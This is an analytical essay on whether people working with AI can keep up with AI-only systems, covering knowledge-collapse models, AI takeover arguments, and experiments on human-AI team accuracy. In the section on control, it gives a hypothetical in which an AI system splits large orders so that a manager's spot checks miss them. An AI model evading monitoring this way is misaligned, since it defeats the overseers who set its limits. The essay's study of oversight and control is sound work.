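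Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. They were also not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who mainly had it write the code.

A person who can't do a task without AI may still do it very well with AI, but a programmer who has never understood a library will probably struggle to improve it.

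### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model in which these losses can lead to further losses until little human knowledge is left. People in the model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also produce a little general knowledge that everyone can use later. Nobody makes the effort in order to add to general knowledge, because each person's contribution is too small to matter to them.

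AI advises people about their own cases but at first adds no general knowledge. Leaving out some constants, the model is

Y = s + e + A

X_next = 1 / (1/(X + I × e) + D)

where

- X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can predict things with it, and X_next is the stock available to the next generation;
- Y is how precisely a person understands their own case;
- s is what the person knows about it without effort or AI, e is the person's effort, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice;
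- I is the number of people who pool their general knowledge;
- D is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date.

Better AI advice raises Y directly, so people gain less from their own effort and put in less. The next generation then inherits less general knowledge, which makes understanding one's own case less useful and reduces effort further.

Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to rewards. Economists measure this by elasticity, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. In this model the critical value is 4. When the stock X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while actual effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. Actual effort only halves if the elasticity is 2, so the stock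 recovers, but it falls to an eighth if the elasticity is 6, and the stock shrinks towards zero.

If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but does not create this trap. If it is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it only while the accuracy of AI advice stays below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, general knowledge disappears no matter how much the society started with.

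In the model, several measures could prevent a collapse. Better pooling always helps, although for large groups each tenfold increase in I raises the critical accuracy by only a fixed amount. Required training, such as medical school, keeps effort from falling too far. A regulator could also suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers and then limit its accuracy. When pooling is very effective and the elasticity is above 4, the best accuracy for people's long-run welfare is more than 80 percent of the accuracy that causes collapse, so a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error.

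If AI produces general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge can no longer fall to zero. In the model, this even increases human effort, because knowing about one's own case is more useful when there is more general knowledge to combine with it. AI clearly produces general knowledge in mathematics, as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture showed, so the basic version of the model is already wrong there. The basic version may fit better in fields where checking a new claim takes years.

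*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model's original assumption about AI and notes that nobody has measured the elasticity on which its conclusions depend. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model makes one decision about effort and is then replaced, with no overlap between old and young. Real societies contain older people who teach and volunteers who enjoy answering strangers' questions, and these people produce some general knowledge deliberately.

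The Stack Overflow figures support the first step of the model, in which AI replaces an activity that used to add to public knowledge. Nobody has yet shown the next step, in which the loss of public knowledge makes people's own learning less worthwhile, so they do even less of it. Knowledge collapse is therefore a possibility worth watching for, but there isn't yet enough evidence to forecast it.

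### Where AI helps people share knowledge

AI can also help people learn from one another. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler led an experiment at Google DeepMind with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups discussed divisive political questions using a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member wrote an opinion. One language model drafted several statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate a vote and select a winning statement, then revised it after members criticised it.

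Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided after the discussion. The mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional. A group can also agree on something false, so agreement isn't the same as knowledge. But the method lets people take in more opinions than they could read, since a model can condense 10,000 of them into a page, provided people trust it not to leave out the important ones.

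Tutoring can spread skills that already exist among people. In 2024, Rose Wang and colleagues tested a tool called Tutor CoPilot with 900 human tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. The tool suggested what the tutor might say next, such as a question to lead the child towards the answer. Children whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for those with lower-rated tutors. The designers based the suggestions on how expert teachers think, so weaker tutors were in effect learning from those experts.

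Translation lets more people learn from one another. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues found in 2016 that more than a third of documents on nature conservation from a single year were in languages other than English, so many researchers would never find them. There is less evidence on how much translation changes what people do, but Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2019 that exports on eBay rose by 10.9 percent after the company introduced better machine translation. The effect on knowledge could be smaller, since each extra learner adds less than the last in Henrich's formula, but the formula leaves out the different training and problems that speakers of other languages bring.

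### Which effects depend on design

The early fall in public questions is the best-established harmful effect, because it appeared relative to comparison sites and continued for years. Some AI tools also make people's work more alike and leave learners knowing less, but both effects shrank or disappeared in experiments with a different tool, so using AI does not inevitably cause them. Lasting loss of skill among experts remains unproven.

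Developers could also design AI tools to restore some public sharing. A coding assistant that has solved a new problem could offer to publish the solution, with the user's permission and private details removed. Variety may depend on who supplies the models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows in another theoretical model that AI systems trained on local or specialised information reliably improve what people learn, while replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

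The second half of premise 3 can therefore be true, but only if people and companies choose the tools that make it true, and many have reasons not to. A student who wants to finish homework quickly will prefer a chatbot that gives the answer, and a company that learns from private conversations gains nothing by helping its competitors read them.

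## Comparing AI with people who have AI

Even if people kept sharing everything they learned, AI-only systems could use the same knowledge, and might use it better. According to premise 4, people would not fall behind, because human–AI teams can match AI-only systems. The main arguments for this premise are that people usually compare AI with a lone person, which leaves out both the society that person lives in and the AI that person can use.

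### A genius in the Stone Age

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. That argument often begins with the claim that people dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so anything more intelligent than people would dominate people.

Grace replies by comparing the characters Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also lives among people who coordinate better, through banks and the internet, while Alice's tribe might occasionally meet and trade with others.

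Intelligence doesn't seem to make a huge difference within one society either, since today's geniuses live much as average people do. An AI system twice as intelligent as anyone alive would therefore not get technology that is twice as good. One person adds almost nothing to a society's technology, so doubling that contribution would still add very little. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

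This is a good argument against a single, slightly superhuman machine quickly taking over the world. Grace recognises that it is much weaker against a large population of AI systems. Her best guess is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at absorbing the common stock of knowledge and at coordinating. If those abilities explain human success, AI may be even better placed to compete with people than the argument about individual intelligence implies. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day did so through a collective effort, more like the Manhattan Project than the work of a single genius such as von Neumann.

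Grace has two reservations about this. People learn some things by living in a society, and AI systems may not find these on the internet. What people can do with their knowledge also depends on whether others employ them, listen to them or elect them, and society may not give AI systems the same opportunities, though people could choose to change that.

She also mentions in a footnote that some achievements are an exception because they depend on the ability of the best individual, however many others there are. If the hardest mathematics problem anyone can solve is at level 9, human society can't solve one at level 10, and the first AI to do so surpasses everybody at once. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which had eluded mathematicians for 80 years, looks like an example.

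### A moving target

Grace's second argument is that "human level" keeps rising as people acquire better tools. An AI agent that made art by itself would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an AI image generator. If people get each new AI capability as a tool, agents might never have an overwhelming advantage at important tasks. Grace argues that even if agents were still better than people, a smaller gap would slow any loss of human control and make it easier to prevent, for example by subsidising human involvement.

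She lists three advantages that an agent might have over a person with a tool. First, developers may be unable to build a tool that matches the agent's ability. Second, an agent knows the final goal and can adapt every step to it, while a tool handles one part of the task. Third, it is easier to use an ability in one's own head than to pick up a tool. Somebody who multiplies quickly in their head will do it often, and so may buy cheaper groceries. But for a large financial decision, anyone can take the time to find a calculator. So agents might be better in fast exchanges, while people with tools might still do most of the large, important tasks, such as advanced science.

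In mathematics this has already turned out differently, since no researcher steered the second Fermat project. Reading the agents' two billion tokens would take one person about 50 years of full-time work at 250 words a minute, but nobody had to read them because a program could check the proof. A calculator also causes little delay, because its user needs only one number from it. But when a person must follow the work to decide what comes next, a bigger task means a longer delay.

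### People acting with AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". They prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. AI is another such tool, so when it improves, its users become more powerful too.

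Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess is an exception. Machines calculate so much faster than people that a person working with one can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think speed matters this much in few real-world tasks. When it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people remain in control of the whole system. In many other fields, including election forecasting, they expect unavoidable uncertainty to stop AI from doing much better than trained people.

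The general claim can be true by definition. If the comparison is always with a person plus the latest AI, every improvement in AI also counts for the person. In a later reply to critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that advances in AI can "improve the performance of both sides". The claim would then still be true if AI did all the work and a person pressed a button to accept it. It is informative about whether people keep up only if it means that the person contributes or decides something.

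### Can a team always adopt the AI's answer?

A team of people with an AI could give any answer that the same AI would give alone, so the best result open to the team is at least as good as the AI's. The team may still do worse, because people don't always choose the best option.

Suppose an AI system answers questions and a person may overrule it. Then

team accuracy = a + f(1 − a) − sa

where

- a is the share of questions that the AI gets right;
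- f is the share of the AI's mistakes that the person corrects;
- s is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person replaces with wrong ones.

A person who always defers corrects none of the AI's mistakes and spoils none of its correct answers (f and s are both zero), so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the person corrects half of its mistakes, accuracy rises by 5 points, but spoiling 5.6 percent of the correct answers cancels that gain. As the AI gets more accurate, it takes fewer wrong objections to cancel the benefit of correcting half of its mistakes. With an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, spoiling about 0.5 percent of the correct answers is enough.

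In practice, people wrongly overrule AI. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from a working paper that recruiters were only about 74 percent accurate when using an AI that was 85 percent accurate. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes radiologists who did no better on average with an AI tool, although the tool outperformed about three-quarters of them.

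*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that a sensible rule for settling disagreements, such as following whoever is more confident, can make a team less accurate than its less accurate member. The paper considers yes-or-no questions on which each member gives a calibrated probability, meaning that things they call 90 percent likely are true 90 percent of the time. It proves that any rule that never does worse than the less accurate member, in any situation, must essentially always follow the same member.

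An example with 150 patients shows what can go wrong:

| Patients | Doctor's judgment | AI's judgment | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% likely to be ill | 90% likely to be ill | All ill |
| 10 | 90% likely to be ill | 60% likely to be healthy | All healthy |
| 10 | 60% likely to be healthy | 90% likely to be ill | All healthy |
| 40 | 60% likely to be healthy | 60% likely to be healthy | 20 healthy, 20 ill |

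The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 100 patients a 90 percent chance of being ill, and 90 of them are. The doctor gives the other 50 a 60 percent chance of being healthy, and 30 of them are. The same is true of the AI, so each gets 120 of the 150 patients right, or 80 percent. But a team that follows the more confident member gets all 20 disagreements wrong, and its accuracy falls to 73 percent. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. This happens because each member's probabilities are accurate across all patients, but not among the patients on whom the two disagree.

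If they kept records, they could learn to trust the less confident member in these disagreements, which would raise their accuracy to 87 percent. Peng and colleagues found that successful ways of combining judgments depend on either this kind of learning or members who judge independently. The theorem also allows an exception for a member who is completely certain and never wrong when certain, who can safely overrule the other. A team could therefore let the AI decide and have the person step in only for obvious errors, though even 95 percent confidence is too low for a guarantee.

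The theorem shows that only a team that almost always follows the AI can be sure of never doing worse than the AI, so the original argument guarantees little. It doesn't show that teams usually do badly, because a rule that fails in one situation may work well in most others.

Even that guarantee holds only if time doesn't matter. Hinton's niece spends five minutes on each letter of complaint, while a chatbot can write a draft in seconds. If a service sent the drafts without anyone reading them, she could match its speed only by not reading them either, and then she would add nothing.

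### A manager who signs everything

Suppose an AI system proposes 400 orders a day for a supermarket chain, and a manager has to sign each one. If she signs them all unread, the chain has output parity, because it gets the same results as the AI alone would, just as quickly. It still lacks control parity, because if the system began buying from a supplier she disapproved of, she would sign those orders too. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" for a person forced to assist a machine, and *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety* gives an Amazon warehouse worker as an example. The manager's job may have become much like the warehouse worker's, despite her better title.

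If she spent three minutes understanding each order, she would need 20 hours a day. The chain could keep control by hiring two more managers, but that would make its orders slower and more expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when a person must approve everything an AI does, the person usually ends up approving things without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor.

They recommend forms of control that don't require a person to approve each action. People can audit a system, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict its access, make its actions reversible, and install automatic stops. The manager could ban certain suppliers, read the 10 largest orders each day, and check 20 of the rest at random. At three minutes an order, this would take her an hour and a half.

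If two of the smaller orders each day were bad, her random checks would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one on a given day, but an 88 percent chance of finding at least one within 20 working days. She would probably discover a persistent problem within a month, but only after most of the bad orders had gone out. That may be good enough if the chain can return the goods, but not if a single bad order could poison its customers. She still sets the aims and limits but no longer knows the reasons for most of the decisions, so control parity is a matter of degree.

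### Do people add up to a superintelligence?

Grace also points out that people keep corporations more or less under control, even though corporations have goals, can do far more than any individual, and don't want exactly what people want. She suggests that if the usual argument about AI would also predict that corporations destroy humanity, something is missing from it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl goes further and says that superintelligence already surrounds us in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures.

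Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of an AI takeover, replied to Grace that people can't combine into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, someone would need to give those corporations the right values. *Are corporations superintelligent* defends the first point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. Corporations have some collective superintelligence, because they can divide a job such as designing a smartphone among many people. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and hiring more average thinkers doesn't produce better thinking than the best of them can do.

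Soares is right about groups of people without AI, but Premise 4 is about people who have it, and a company can buy AI that works faster than its staff. The staff may then slow the company down. However, people can restrain corporations partly because corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order or report it to a journalist. If a company replaced its staff with 10,000 AI agents, it would keep this safeguard only if the agents would do the same.

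Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky also doubt that people could keep up by enhancing themselves. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares enhanced people to cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with the Model T car. Such a horse is possible in principle, but the cars would arrive first. This is a good argument against relying on brain implants, but it doesn't apply to ordinary human–AI teams. People could benefit from cars by driving them, without needing faster horses. How long AI will need people to direct it matters more for premise 4.

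### A person standing on a train

The writer Scott Alexander responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He borrows an example from a partly joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. A person and the train they are standing on are together in some sense larger than either alone, but trains are still larger than people. Alexander grants that close comparisons of intelligence, such as between Mozart and Einstein, can be meaningless. But he argues that Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and that AI could surpass people by so much that the close comparisons stop mattering.

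Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that what matters is who controls the AI, which is fair as long as somebody does. But a person who doesn't control the AI adds as much to their combined power as one who does, so that power doesn't show whether the person is in charge.

Alexander also argues that there is no fixed human level for AI to stop at. Better tools and methods help exceptional people keep surpassing the previous best, so nobody should assume that the current record is the limit. AI as Normal Technology replies that this is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's own view, because they never thought biology fixed human abilities. Both sides therefore agree that people improve with their tools, but they disagree about whether AI will eventually improve so much that adding a person no longer helps. Only evidence about particular kinds of work can settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede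 that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

Alexander's most serious objection is about control. He accepts that audits and restrictions are useful while AI is close to human level, but compares relying on them later to using ordinary computer security against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. A good password stops most criminals but not a determined state. Intelligence agencies therefore also try to ensure that their own staff are loyal, and Alexander thinks AI developers must likewise ensure that their systems don't want to work against people. In the supermarket example, a system that favoured one supplier could split a large order into several small ones that the manager was less likely to read. She could add a rule against this, but a much more capable system might find a trick she had not thought of.

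Narayanan and Kapoor think control is manageable largely because they don't expect AI to be much more capable than people acting with AI. This reasoning is partly circular. People can act with an AI only if it does roughly what they ask, so the comparison assumes some of the control it is used to argue for.

### When the tools share the same faults

Lack of trust in AI agents could give human–AI teams an advantage. Grace argues that employers will hesitate to use AI agents because nobody understands their values well enough to predict what they will do. Even an agent with good values is risky to employ if nobody can verify those values. Employers may therefore prefer people with AI tools where trust matters and agents are only slightly better.

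Comparing AI with people who have AI makes sense if the danger lies in what an AI might do by itself. For example, a person who keeps the password to a bank account can stop an agent from emptying it. The comparison makes less sense if the danger lies in the AI's advice, because a team may rely on the same advice, and a person who can't tell good advice from bad will pass on the bad advice.

Another objection, from a reader's comment below Grace's essay, is that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs must be better than a person and an AI. This doesn't follow, because two copies of an AI may make the same mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. Three copies with identical mistakes are right only 80 percent of the time. A person who makes different mistakes can therefore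 be more useful than another copy, even if the person is less accurate.

The same calculation counts against teams that depend heavily on their tools. Suppose a regulator checks a bank's lending system with an assistant built on the same model. If the model misses a certain kind of risk, the lending system and the assistant will probably both miss it. The regulator's check is independent only if the regulator uses knowledge the model lacks or investigates even when the assistant reports no problem.

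Using a different company's model would help, but models trained on similar text may still share some mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee the more capable ones, though a simpler system may fail to understand what it is checking. The regulator could also test the lending system on old loans, where the bank already knows who repaid. This test doesn't require trusting any AI's judgment, but for a new kind of loan the regulator may have to wait years for the results.

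## When a person improves on a stronger AI

When a less accurate person and an AI make different mistakes, how much the person can add depends partly on how the team combines their answers. A team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. When the AI is the stronger of the two, premise 4 requires only that the team match the AI, which is more than augmentation but less than synergy.

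### Mixing two estimates

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate how many umbrellas a shop will sell next month. Neither guesses too high or too low on average. The standard deviation, or typical size, of the person's errors is σ_H, and the AI's is σ_A. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

If the team gives the person's estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of its error (the average squared error) is

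V = w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H

As w changes, V follows a U-shaped curve. The best weight is at the bottom of the curve, where the slope is zero:

2wσ_H² − 2(1 − w)σ_A² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσ_Aσ_H = 0

Solving this for w gives

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H)

The numerator is zero when ρ = σ_A/σ_H, so at that correlation the team should ignore the person. At higher correlations the weight is negative, and the team would do best to move slightly away from what the person says.

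If a person's errors are twice as large as the AI's, with σ_H = 2, σ_A = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the best weight for the person's estimate is 0.4/3.8, or about 10.5 percent. This weight cuts the error variance from 1 to about 0.96, while a plain average of the two estimates raises it to 1.55. The variance is symmetrical around the best weight, so the person helps only if the team knows to keep the weight below about 21 percent. Above that, the team does worse than the AI alone.

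*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to picture where the correlation comes from. Each estimate is the average of many equally useful clues, and the errors are correlated because the person and the AI share some of them. In the umbrella example, the AI might have 100 clues and the person 25. If the AI already has all 25, ρ is 0.5, which is also σ_A/σ_H, and the person's opinion adds nothing. If ρ is 0.3, they share 15 clues and the person has 10 that the AI lacks. If the person told the AI those 10 clues instead of just giving an opinion, the error variance would fall to 100/110, or about 0.91. That reduction is more than twice the one from the best mix.

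As AI improves, the person has less to add. Suppose the AI gathers more clues and the person already has 15 percent of the new ones, as before. By the time the AI has 160 clues, it has 24 of the person's 25, and the best weight for the person's opinion has fallen to 0.7 percent. The gain would shrink even if their errors stayed uncorrelated (ρ = 0). The best mix would then reduce the AI's error variance by a fraction σ_A²/(σ_A² + σ_H²), which is 20 percent when the person's errors are twice as large as the AI's and 1 percent when they are ten times as large.

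### What the experiments found

In most experiments, human-AI teams have done worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

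| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |

So teams commonly achieved augmentation but not synergy. They usually achieved synergy when the person was stronger than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The second result counts directly against premise 4.

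Two of the experiments had the same design and used AIs that were 73 percent accurate. In one, participants identified birds in photographs. They were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made per 100 pictures. In the other, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 55 percent alone, little better than guessing, and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

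About 85 percent of the results came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 of the 370 came from creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The average gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A possible reason is that creative work lets a person supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average result of those experiments was positive, but three are too few to support a conclusion.

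These results come from older AI, mostly systems built to make one kind of prediction. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*) published a similar review of generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents did the searching, reading and calculation, and found 1,955 results in 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, with a g of +0.53. In the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a g of −0.35.

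The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Teams did better in experiments where the person and the AI divided the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so few of its experiments can have tested the best models of late 2026. Newer models probably wouldn't make synergy easier, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

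Results varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so an average of −0.23 or −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. The conditions under which teams succeed matter more than the average.

### Learning when to trust the AI

In the 2024 review, explaining the AI's answers surprisingly made no significant difference to synergy. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because participants rarely had a chance to learn. They recorded how each experiment in the review's 74 papers worked. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included experiments that gave participants this feedback.

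The average synergy was +0.30 when people had both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they had explanations but no feedback. This makes sense, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, and people need to see some convincing explanations turn out to be wrong before they know which to doubt. Feedback also gives a team the track record it needs to learn whom to follow when members disagree, which was one of the ways around the theorem Peng and colleagues proved.

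The evidence for this is still thin. The positive figure comes from 24 results and is so uncertain that the true value could be zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about the experiments might explain the difference. Feedback may also just teach people to defer to the AI, and even complete deference would produce only output parity, not synergy. In three experiments with trial-by-trial records, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually learned to go along with a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

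Feedback is also much easier to give in an experiment than at work. A radiologist may not learn for months whether a faint shadow was cancer, and may never find out if the patient went to another hospital.

### Good enough to help, good enough to replace

The clue model explains why advice can do harm. A person who knew exactly which clues they shared with the AI could never lose by hearing its opinion. But experiments have found that people often treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor finds a scan worrying, and an AI that has read the same scan agrees. The doctor then counts the scan twice and becomes more certain than the evidence justifies.

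Amin and colleagues assume that people always make this mistake, and calculate who does best as the AI gets better. They measure ability by precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance. The results depend on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The table applies their formulas to a case where general background knowledge is as informative as the person's own clues, and gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

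| Overlap | The AI begins to help the person at | The AI alone is best from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any precision | 3.1 |
| 45% | Any precision | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Synergy exists only between the two thresholds. With an overlap of 60 percent, an AI with less than 0.4 times the person's precision makes the person worse, one with 0.4 to 1.2 times produces synergy, and a more precise one should work alone. With an overlap of 80 percent, synergy never happens, because the AI becomes good enough to replace the person before it becomes good enough to help. A person who shares only 20 percent of the AI's clues remains useful until the AI is about three times as precise, when the person's typical error is nearly 1.8 times as large as the AI's.

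The paper concludes that an improving AI will eventually do best alone if people keep using its advice in the same flawed way. This conclusion depends on the flaw, because people who learned to allow for shared evidence would remain useful for longer. In the model, a person who did so perfectly would never make the AI's answer worse. However, the first example shows how small their contribution could become. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in real jobs, so the model can't predict when any profession will reach the second threshold.

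The model also suggests that developers should train AI to tell people what they are likely to miss. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a language model trained to do this. People who used its hints to moderate online content made the right decision 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent without them. This is augmentation, and it came from a system designed to complement people, whereas most AI systems are designed to be as accurate as possible by themselves.

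Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, look for limits on how well a team could do if it knew each member's answer and confidence and combined them in the best possible way. They argue that above some level of correlation between the members' errors, no rule for combining this information can beat the better member. When such members disagree, both are usually close to guessing, so their confidence is little help in telling who is right. Below that level, a team gains more if its members are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong.

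Their formula for the critical correlation is less useful than the general point because they derived it for members who are right only slightly more than half the time. For two members who are each 80 percent accurate, it gives a value of 3.2, although no correlation can be greater than 1. The general point agrees with the umbrella example, where a less accurate person becomes useless once ρ reaches σ_A/σ_H. But neither result covers a team whose members talk to each other. One member can then supply a fact that leads the other to an answer neither had, much as the person in the umbrella example could have passed on 10 clues.

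### An inventory game where teams won

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found synergy in a task where the AI was slightly better than people. The 69 participants in a classroom experiment managed the stock of one product at a time, using real sales data. Each period, they decided how many units to order, earning money on every sale and paying to store unsold units. A standard algorithm calculated a suggested order size from past demand, and a language model could follow or change that suggestion.

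Each participant was scheduled to play three games, with a different kind of help in each. The researchers also ran the algorithm and the AI without any people.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| AI, after seeing the algorithm's suggestion | 0.482 |
| AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the algorithm's suggestion | 0.466 |
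| Person, after seeing the AI's suggestion and reasons | 0.534 |

Teams in which the person made the final decision beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone by about 10 percent. The comparison is a little unusual because the people "alone" still had the algorithm's advice. But the result is an exception to the usual pattern, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

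The average score could rise without anyone benefiting from teamwork, in the sense of beating both the AI and their own unaided ability, if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues could not check for this directly because no one played the same game twice, so they compared the distribution of scores with and without the AI. Suppose 80 percent of people could not have reached a certain score alone or by copying the AI, but only 20 percent of people who teamed up with the AI fell short of it. Then at least 60 percent must have gained from teamwork. With this method, they estimated that at least 60 percent of people benefited in one game, and at least 30 and 36 percent in the other two.

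The results were less consistent for the average gain in each game, which was clearly positive in only one of the three and slightly negative in the game where the AI was strongest. The models in the paper's wider tests were also fairly small and fast, such as Gemini 3 Flash, so people might add less to a more capable model.

How people took part also mattered. When the AI placed the orders and a person advised it every four periods, the team did no better than the AI alone. People added value by looking at each order, which takes more of their time than occasional guidance. This raises doubts about proposals to keep people in charge through occasional checks, although Baek and colleagues note that a better way of passing instructions to the AI might change the result.

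### Doctors with better AI

Further experiments in medicine mostly fit the pattern of augmentation without synergy. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

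Whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first might matter. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, reports a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together did better than either alone if ChatGPT made the first diagnosis, but not if it gave the second opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders in a randomised trial. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with the AI in either order than with ordinary resources, but working together was not clearly better than leaving the diagnosis to the AI. Changing the order therefore does not dependably make the pair better than either member alone.

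A study of skin disease shows how much a team can lose by choosing badly between two answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their minds. The counts in the study make it possible to compare what they did with what they could have done:

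| Method | Share of 736 answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing the AI's answer | 82.6% |
| Always accepting the AI's answer | 87.5% |
| Always choosing correctly when the two differed | 94.0% |

The physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong. If they had recognised all 48 and otherwise followed the AI, they would have beaten it easily. In practice, they kept their right answer in 31 of the 48, but they also rejected the AI's correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had started out wrong.

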